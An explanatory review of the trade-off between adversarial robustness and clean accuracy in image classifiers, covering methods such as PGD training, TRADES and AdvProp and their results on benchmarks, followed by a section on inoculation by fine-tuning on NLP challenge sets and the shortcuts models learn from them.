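Training an image classifier to withstand deliberately altered inputs usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones, often by several percentage points. The loss depends on the kind of alteration and the amount of data, and sometimes there is none. The training protects best against alterations like those it used.

Models are trained for robustness because slight changes to an input can make them fail. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that an ordinary network correctly classified 95.2 per cent of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When an attacker could change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice, the network got 0.8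 per cent right. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy, and accuracy on inputs altered to cause errors is called robust accuracy.

### How adversarial training works

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

**minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]**

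Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's parameters and δ the alteration, which may change no pixel value by more than ε. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
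3. Cut back any change larger than ε, and repeat the step, typically about ten times.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

The attack in these steps is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. This version of the general objective, task loss plus weighted specification loss, has no L_task and uses the loss on altered images as L_spec. Training this way is slow because every attack step needs its own gradient computation. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), although faster versions exist.

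Training against a weak attack lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) used a single-step attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The drop was larger when Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained a network called EfficientNet-B3 with a five-step attack and no clean images. It reached 78.2 per cent on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 81.7 per cent after ordinary training.

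### Choosing the balance with TRADES

A developer may want to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and Xing's method, TRADES, starts from the fact that an attacker can succeed in two ways. Either the model already gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the input right but the decision boundary is within the attacker's reach:

**robust error = clean error + boundary error**

TRADES gives each part its own term. Writing f(x) for the model's output on x, it minimises the average of

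**L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))**

The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second measures how far the prediction moves when an attacker alters the input, and it does not use the label. This robustness term has weight 1/λ, so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

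| Penalty weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range.

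The paper also gives an invented example in which clean and robust accuracy conflict completely. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate between yes and no in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always predicts yes is right half the time, and no attack can lower its accuracy. TRADES approaches the perfect classifier as λ grows and the constant one as λ shrinks to zero.

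### An example in which the trade-off is unavoidable

The stripes are artificial because nearby points always have different labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a subtler example that resembles how classifiers combine evidence. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, which equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise
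- many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time. As a result, ordinary training will rely heavily on the weak features.

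Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. That is tiny compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1, but if every shift is against the label, the average of the weak features has mean −0.03y, and its sign is right only 0.13 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attack cannot change its sign. A model that uses only this feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training leads to that model, whose clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than that of the weak-feature average.

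No classifier can avoid the conflict. To be more than 95 per cent accurate, a model must sometimes follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, because the strong one is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The attacker can reverse the weak features of a normal case, which makes it look exactly like one of those exceptions. Tsipras and Santurkar's theorem shows that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. So 99 per cent clean accuracy allows at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and 96 per cent allows at most 76 per cent. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

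*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a good objection to applying this result to photographs. It argues that the attacker in the example does not produce proper adversarial examples. When the strong feature is wrong and the attacker reverses the weak ones, all the evidence points to the other label, so it is odd to blame a classifier for choosing it. By contrast, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat. The theorem proves that a trade-off can be inherent, but whether it is inherent for images depends on how image classes are arranged.

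### Are image classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between the closest images with different labels, defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can move an image by 0.031. Across four datasets, the smallest distances were at least three times the attack size after the researchers removed a few duplicated or very noisy images.

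If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes an image of a cat by less than r, the result is still less than r from a cat image and more than r from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and Rashtchian conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

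The conclusion is plausible, but the distances are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two different photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one pixel. The ideal classifier also requires a list of every possible image of each class, which nobody has. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a network can learn such a classifier from a realistic number of examples.

Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning from limited data. An adversarially trained network reached about 93 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5 per cent on the test images. Its clean accuracy on the test images was 83.5 per cent, compared with 93.8 for ordinary training. The researchers then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. With TRADES at its highest weight, dropout raised robust accuracy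 from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent and clean accuracy from 84.5 to 84.7, which was still about nine points below ordinary training.

### Can more data remove the cost?

Raghunathan and Xie explain how correct extra examples can make a model worse when data is limited. In a simplified version of their argument, the outcome equals feature 1, and feature 2 has no effect. The initial training data contains no information about either feature, so training that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data gives both a weight of 0. One correct example is then added, in which both features are 1 and the outcome is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the true weights are 1 and 0.

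The error on feature 1 has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, but feature 2 now has an error of 0.5 where it had none. To get the average squared error, we square each of these errors, multiply it by the feature's variance among real inputs (v₁ or v₂), and add the results. The total goes from v₁ to (v₁ + v₂)/4, which is an increase whenever v₂ is more than three times v₁. Altered copies of training images can have the same effect. They contain correct information about small changes, but the way the network fits them makes its predictions worse elsewhere. With enough data, the examples would determine both weights and the problem would disappear.

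The remedy they test is robust self-training, which uses images without labels:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new model on all the images, with both the ordinary loss and the loss on altered copies.

Training on the ordinary model's labels keeps the new model's predictions on real images close to the ordinary model's, while training on the altered copies makes the new model robust. The paper proves that, for linear regression without noise, this method never has higher clean error than ordinary training. The table gives the paper's results for CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images.

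| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The half a million extra images raised both kinds of accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped ordinary training, so adversarial training's 91.8 per cent should be compared with the 96.4 per cent that ordinary training reached with the same images. The extra images narrowed the gap between the two from 7.9 points to 4.6.

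Training for robustness to some alterations did not reduce clean accuracy. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten random alterations raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent. Real photographs also vary in angle and position, so this training probably helps the network classify unaltered images too.

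The evidence is mixed on how the amount of labelled data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data was scarce, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it when data was plentiful. Both findings could be true, and a 2020 theoretical study by Min and colleagues describes a setting in which the gap between adversarially trained and standard models first widens with more data and then closes.

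### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Xie and Tan used adversarial examples purely to improve recognition of ordinary images. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because clean and adversarial images have different statistics. Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, the average and spread don't match either kind.

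AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and altered images and shares the rest of the network between them. After training, developers discard the layers for altered images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest standard network in that family, from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and larger ones gained at least 0.6.

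So adversarial examples do not inherently reduce clean accuracy. But AdvProp was designed to improve recognition, so its gain does not prove that a model can withstand strong attacks without losing clean accuracy. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the method also greatly increases the compute needed for training, and that shortening training to use an ordinary amount of compute severely reduces its accuracy.

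### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In the cases so far, adversarial training improved the metric it targets. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that with little data it can fail to do even that if the alteration hides what the model should recognise. They tested three such alterations: a two-by-two-pixel black square placed anywhere on a CIFAR-10 image, and motion blur or a lighting change applied only to the bird in a photograph.

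Their theory covers a linear classifier with one informative feature, equal to +s or −s according to the label, and many features of pure noise. The attacker can move the informative feature towards the other class. With d features, n training examples, noise of variance 1 and an attack of size a, the robust error is roughly

**Φ( −(s − t)(s − a) / √(d/n) )**

where t is the size of the attack used in training and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take s = 6, 10,000 features and 50 examples. Ordinary training (t = 0) gives a clean error of about 0.5 per cent and an error of 26 per cent under an attack of size 4.5. Training against that same attack raises the clean error to 26 per cent and the error under attack to 44. The training attack shrinks the useful feature from 6 to 1.5, and the classifier fits the noise instead. It does become less likely to change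 its answer under attack, but it starts from many more wrong answers.

The experiments with real images followed the same pattern. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell water birds from land birds. Under changes of lighting, adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With motion blur, it hurt at 20 images and helped at 50. Weaker training attacks gave better results here, contrary to the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. A developer with a few dozen images should therefore compare the robust model with an ordinary one under attack before assuming it is more robust.

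### The cost today

Most papers on adversarial training do not report how accurate the same network would have been without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The newest of these models dates from 2024. The average loss in the table is based on the 90 robust models for which Bunzel could find an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture. The other columns describe the most robust model on each dataset and the best ordinary model of any kind. In the second row, the limit applies to the combined size of the changes to all pixels instead of to the change in each pixel.

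| Dataset and attack limit | Average loss in clean accuracy | Most robust model: clean | Most robust model: robust | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

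The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Bunzel also gives a higher average loss there, 17.5 points, which includes approximate matches between architectures. That figure is doubtful because the gap for the most robust CIFAR-100 model implies that a comparable ordinary network would score 95.34 per cent, exactly the score the paper gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10.

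Even the exact matches are imperfect comparisons, because the ordinary scores come from other people's training runs. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra data, which may hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. Methods have since improved on both clean and robust accuracy. The best-known TRADES model from 2019 had 84.9 per cent clean and about 56 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6 and 75.3 per cent now. A developer using any one method still has to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but gives up less with the better methods.

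Training for robustness can also lower clean accuracy considerably while barely improving robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a stronger attack late in the training of an already good method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7 to 50.9. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites work in which adversarial training created large differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data, which averages can hide.

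Adapting image classifiers to resist attack usually harms their overall performance. Yet, as Roth and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act implicitly assumes that adapting a system to meet a specification will not harm its overall performance.

### Robustness on new images

To be useful, a robust model must be protected against more than the images and attacks used in training. Even with the same attack, protection can fade on new images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training. Ordinary networks can usually train for a very long time without getting worse on new data, but adversarially trained networks got worse soon after the first reduction in the size of the training steps. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8 per cent and ended at 48.6, although the loss on altered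 training images kept falling. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent.

This is ordinary overfitting to the training images, and the simplest remedy worked best: stop training at the peak. Penalties on large parameters and several kinds of data augmentation did no better by themselves. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the 56.6 per cent that TRADES had reported, so much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from when its authors stopped. (Rice and colleagues found the peak with the test set, which flatters the result slightly. A developer should use separate validation data.)

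### Other attacks within the same limit

A network can also withstand the attack it trained on but fail against a better one, even when both are limited to the same amount of change to the image. PGD follows gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients uninformative can stop PGD without making the network robust. Zhang and colleagues list four such defences on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy fell to between 0 and 9 per cent once other researchers designed attacks to bypass them.

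AutoAttack combines four attacks to make such failures easier to find. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that, for most of them, the robust accuracy originally reported was more than ten percentage points too high. The late-strengthening experiment from 2025 showed a milder version of this problem, with accuracy rising by 1.0 point under PGD but only 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

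Weak attacks can reverse a comparison of two models' robustness. Raising the TRADES penalty weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under the PGD attack from 49.1 to 56.6 per cent but lowered it under the C&W attack from 84.0 to 81.2 per cent. The C&W attack barely harmed either model in this test, so the drop mostly reflected the higher-weight model's lower accuracy on clean inputs.

### Other kinds of alteration

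The example with one strong and 10,000 weak features shows why protection against one kind of alteration may not extend to another. The robust model relies on the strong feature because small shifts cannot reverse it. But an attacker who can change only one feature, by as much as 2, can reverse the strong feature whenever it is right, which brings the robust model's accuracy to zero. This attacker barely affects the model that averages the weak features, because a shift of 2 in one of them moves the average by 0.0002. That model fails instead against small shifts to many features at once.

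In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to some types of alteration must conflict with robustness to others in a simple statistical setting. In real networks, they found that training against one type sometimes made a network more vulnerable to another. Networks trained against several types together did not match the robustness of networks trained against each type separately. On MNIST, a network trained against alterations limited in three different ways had only about 50 per cent robust accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three.

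Later models have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across attacks, the models were less accurate than random guessing.

### Noise, blur and ImageNet-C

Most disturbances in practice, such as camera noise, lens blur and snow, don't come from an attacker. Training on such distortions works very well for the ones used, but here too the gain may carry over only partly to others.

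In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted photographs and compared them with people. The networks beat people on exactly the distortions they had trained on, but did very badly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but training on the first did not prepare a network for the second.

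That result depends on how the noise is chosen. Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise improved a ResNet-50's performance on many corruptions absent from its training. Their main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, weather and compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. Its usual score is the mean corruption error, which averages the errors over all types, scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100.

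Training on adversarial examples can also make models more robust to image corruptions. One such method, AdvProp, cut EfficientNet-B7's mean corruption error by 6.5 points, to 52.9, even though the network was not trained on the benchmark's corruptions. Xie and colleagues found some improvement in every network they tested.

A good score on ImageNet-C may overstate how well a model copes with corruption in general. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the more closely training augmentations resembled the benchmark's corruptions, the better the model did. They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles and checkerboard patterns. Several recent augmentation methods did markedly worse on it. Their developers may have fitted them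 to ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions by keeping whatever improved their ImageNet-C scores, even though they had not trained on the benchmark itself.

### New photographs

All these corruptions are computer-generated changes to existing images. Natural shifts, such as new photographs from other sources or objects in unusual settings, are harder to imitate. AdvProp's results varied widely on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that classifiers often mislabel. EfficientNet-B7 gained 7.0 points, to 44.7 per cent, but EfficientNet-B3 gained only 0.1, even though its mean corruption error had fallen by 5.1.

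Taori and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models generally do better on new photographs, so the researchers checked whether each model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By that standard, robustness to synthetic changes carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, and most robustness methods gave no benefit. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but was far from closing the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new photographs.

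A year later, OpenAI's CLIP gave much stronger support to that exception. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, using a loss with no robustness term, and tested it on ImageNet classes without further training. The gap between its accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy under natural shifts was up to 75 per cent smaller than for ordinary ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

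## What does fine-tuning on a small challenge set show?

Fine-tuning on a small challenge set shows how easily a model can learn to pass that set and how much accuracy it loses on its original task. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned the skill the set is meant to test, because a few hundred similar examples can be enough to teach it a shortcut.

When a model fails a challenge set, the cause may lie in its training data or in the model itself. The data may contain too few sentences of a certain kind, so that the model never had a chance to learn them. Or models of that type may be unable to learn the skill even with examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheap way to tell these apart, which is to train the finished model a little further on challenge examples and see how it adapts. The name compares the model to a patient and the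 examples to a small dose of a pathogen. (Inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced, is a different technique that adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts so that the model shows the trait less once the request is gone.)

### The tasks and the challenge sets

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise. The label is entailment if it follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. MultiNLI is a large collection of such pairs from several genres of text. Liu and colleagues took models trained on it and tested them on five of the six "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had generated automatically in 2018.

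| Stress test | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Perhaps no other nation's past has been so turbulent | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
| Negation | The same | The same statement, but ending in "and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | The same, with "and true is true" added five times | The same statement, with nothing added |
| Spelling errors | The speaker has done what was asked | "I have disobeyed your ordets" |
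| Numerical reasoning | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement", in bags of three sizes | "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", in the same bags |

The phrases added in the first three tests are always true, so they don't change the correct label. They target models' reliance on how many words the two sentences share, their tendency to treat any negation word as a sign of contradiction, and their errors when the premise is much longer than the hypothesis.

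The second task is reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question about a paragraph by picking out a stretch of its text. SQuAD, the standard dataset, has 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its usual score, also called F1, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, turned SQuAD into a challenge set, Adversarial SQuAD, by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made the sentence, called a distractor, in four steps:

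1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else, by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and some other words for their opposites.
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 rules.
4. Pay crowdworkers to correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

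In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. Adding the distractor sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" changed the answer from a version of the BiDAF model from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Liu and colleagues used the easier of two versions of the set, in which the choice of distractor does not depend on the model. On that version, people's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, while a single BiDAF model's fell from 75.5 to 45.7.

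### The procedure

1. Train a model on the original data and test it on both the original and the challenge test sets. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
2. Draw a small number of challenge examples, at most 1,000.
3. Continue training on these examples alone. After each pass through them, measure performance on the original validation data, also called the development set. Halve the learning rate whenever this score fails to improve, and stop once it has not improved for five passes.
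4. Repeat with several learning rates and keep the run with the best challenge score.
5. Test the resulting model on both test sets again.

The stopping rule uses only original data, to avoid drawing on extra challenge examples, whose number the experiment is meant to control, and to check that the model has not completely forgotten its first task. Step 4 partly undermines both aims by using challenge scores to choose the learning rate. This selects a run that scores one point higher on the challenge set over a run that scores ten points higher on the original task.

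Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and the original score holds. They conclude that the original data lacked variety and that the challenge set did not expose a weakness in the model.
- Neither score changes. They conclude that this family of models has a fundamental weakness, since it could not adapt even after seeing examples.
- The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. They conclude that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels have different proportions or because one contains accidental clues that the other lacks.

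### What happened on the six sets

The researchers used ESIM and decomposable attention for inference, and BiDAF and QANet for reading comprehension. All four designs date from 2016 to 2018, and none builds on a pretrained language model such as BERT.

| Challenge set | Effect on the gap | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closed over 90% with 100 examples | Held |
| Negation | ESIM closed over 90% with 100 examples | Held |
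| Spelling errors | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch | Little change | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closed all of it with 100 examples, decomposable attention with 750 | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF closed just over 60% with 400 examples | Fell by 7% |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03 per cent of the MultiNLI training data, so the models needed little extra data to learn whatever they lacked on word overlap and negation. The evidence of a fundamental weakness is less convincing. On length mismatch, ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there was little room for improvement. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also reads words letter by letter did no better, so the problem goes beyond unfamiliar words. But misspellings vary from sentence to sentence, while the word-overlap set repeats one phrase, so 1,000 examples may have been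 too few.

### Why a falling original score can reveal a shortcut

A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for something easier to learn in the numerical set. Its 7,596 pairs are divided equally among the three labels. Three rules, applied in order, label 82 per cent of them correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
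2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697.

None of the rules uses the numbers themselves. In ordinary text, a hypothesis containing "more than" can have any of the three labels, so a model that learns these rules will make new mistakes on MultiNLI. This would explain why the original score fell.

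In Adversarial SQuAD, the shortcut is the position of the distractor, which is always the last sentence of the paragraph. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that a model can exploit this. When they trained BiDAF from scratch on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs and copies with distractors added, its F1 on the harder version of the challenge set rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractors to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. Very little of the gain carried over. The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model that had never seen a distractor. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers.

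Yet its score on ordinary paragraphs barely fell, from 75.8 to 75.1, probably because its training included ordinary paragraphs. A model can therefore learn a shortcut without the drop in score that Liu and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

The same doubt applies to the sets where fine-tuning closed the gap and the original score stayed about the same. Every example in the negation set contains the same added phrase, "and false is not true", so a model can do well by ignoring it. MultiNLI presumably almost never contains that phrase, so ignoring it wouldn't lower the original score. Such a model could still misread "No Muslim deserves to die". A drop in the original score reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on the original data.

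In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) repeated the SQuAD experiment with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model. They also tested it on a copy of the challenge set with each paragraph's sentences shuffled, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources. The table gives F1 scores. "Ambiguous" examples are those on which the model's score varied most during a trial training run.

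| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

With random examples, about half of the gain remained on shuffled paragraphs. Chen and Tanrikulu are only partly right to take this improvement as a sign that the benefit does not depend on the distractor's position. The difference between the fixed and shuffled versions grew from 2.0 to 7.4 points, so the model had also learned something about position. Losses on SQuAD and TriviaQA were slightly larger with the ambiguous examples than with random ones, although Chen and Tanrikulu credit the ambiguous examples with doing less damage elsewhere. They describe no separate test portion of the challenge set,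 so up to 700 of its 1,787 questions may have appeared in both training and testing, which would inflate the gains.

### Is the fault in the data or the model?

The procedure needs a challenge set with reasonably balanced labels. In the sixth stress test, on antonyms, every pair is a contradiction. A model fine-tuned on it can learn to answer "contradiction" every time, which gives a perfect score on the challenge set and a poor one on the original test set. Liu and colleagues left this set out of their main analysis because the result would be little help in diagnosing problems with the model or its training data.

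A deeper problem is that the challenge examples used for training and testing are alike. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, showed how this can lead to the wrong diagnosis. They used templates to generate inference pairs about numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI got 39.8 per cent of these pairs right, slightly more than the third expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, it seemed to have mastered them, which by the original method would suggest a gap in MultiNLI. But its performance on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5 per cent, which was already a reason for caution.

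The researchers then trained on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Accuracy stayed below 70 per cent even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. They suggest that the model had mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs, and they conclude that the weakness lies in the model after all.

The results were different for a second skill, recognising which rewordings preserve a sentence's meaning, as when "I baked him a cake" becomes "I baked a cake for him". After fine-tuning, the model did well on verbs it had not seen in training. But a model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. Training examples that vary more in sentence complexity would therefore help.

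These results weaken the distinction between faulty data and faulty models. BERT came close to perfect accuracy on the number task when it had 100,000 examples covering numbers from 2 to 999. Whether it can compare numbers depends on how many examples it gets and how much the test differs from them. Researchers would probably have concluded that BERT failed to learn the task if they had used only 1,000 examples, that it succeeded if they had used 10,000, and that it failed if they had tested it on a new range of numbers.

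### Selecting for both scores

A loss on the original task may also reflect how the researchers chose the final model. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, replaced step 4 of the procedure with what they call lossless inoculation. Among all the runs with a given number of challenge examples, they keep the one with the highest

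**½ · (challenge score + original score)**

Suppose one learning rate gives 95 per cent on the challenge set and 70 on the original data, and another gives 90 and 77. The original procedure selects the first run because it uses only the challenge-set score, whereas averaging the two scores would select the second, by 83.5 to 82.5. Selecting by the average can find a model that does well on both tasks if one exists among the runs, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer tunes for the challenge set alone.

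Richardson and colleagues used up to 3,000 examples from each of eight synthetic sets covering logic and related reasoning. For instance, if all dogs chased some cat, then all small dogs chased a cat. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 47 per cent on average on the six logic sets. Afterwards it scored 98 per cent and had lost only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. ESIM reached 86 per cent on the same sets and lost 5.9 points, and decomposable attention reached 72 per cent and lost 6.7. (The losses are averages that also include two sets on word substitution.)

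All three models had the same challenge data and selection rule, so a large drop in the original score must depend partly on the model, not only on a conflict between the datasets. Decomposable attention, for example, ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "John is taller than Gordon" from the reverse. Because of this weakness it did badly on comparisons, and it also lost accuracy on MultiNLI when fine-tuned on them.

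Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, applied the same selection rule to models that answer multiple-choice science questions. They tested whether the models already understood definitions and categories, for example that a crash landing is a kind of arrival. A model might fail these test questions only because the format was new, so they fine-tuned each model on up to 3,000 of them. They then measured the inoculation cost, which is the drop in accuracy on the original science questions.

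RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, improved from 59 to 89 per cent on questions about narrower categories and lost 1.6 points on its main task. Across all five types of question, it lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points on the main task, compared with 5.1 to 7.1 for ESIM. Richardson and Sabharwal argue that a model that learns quickly and keeps its original accuracy probably had the knowledge already.

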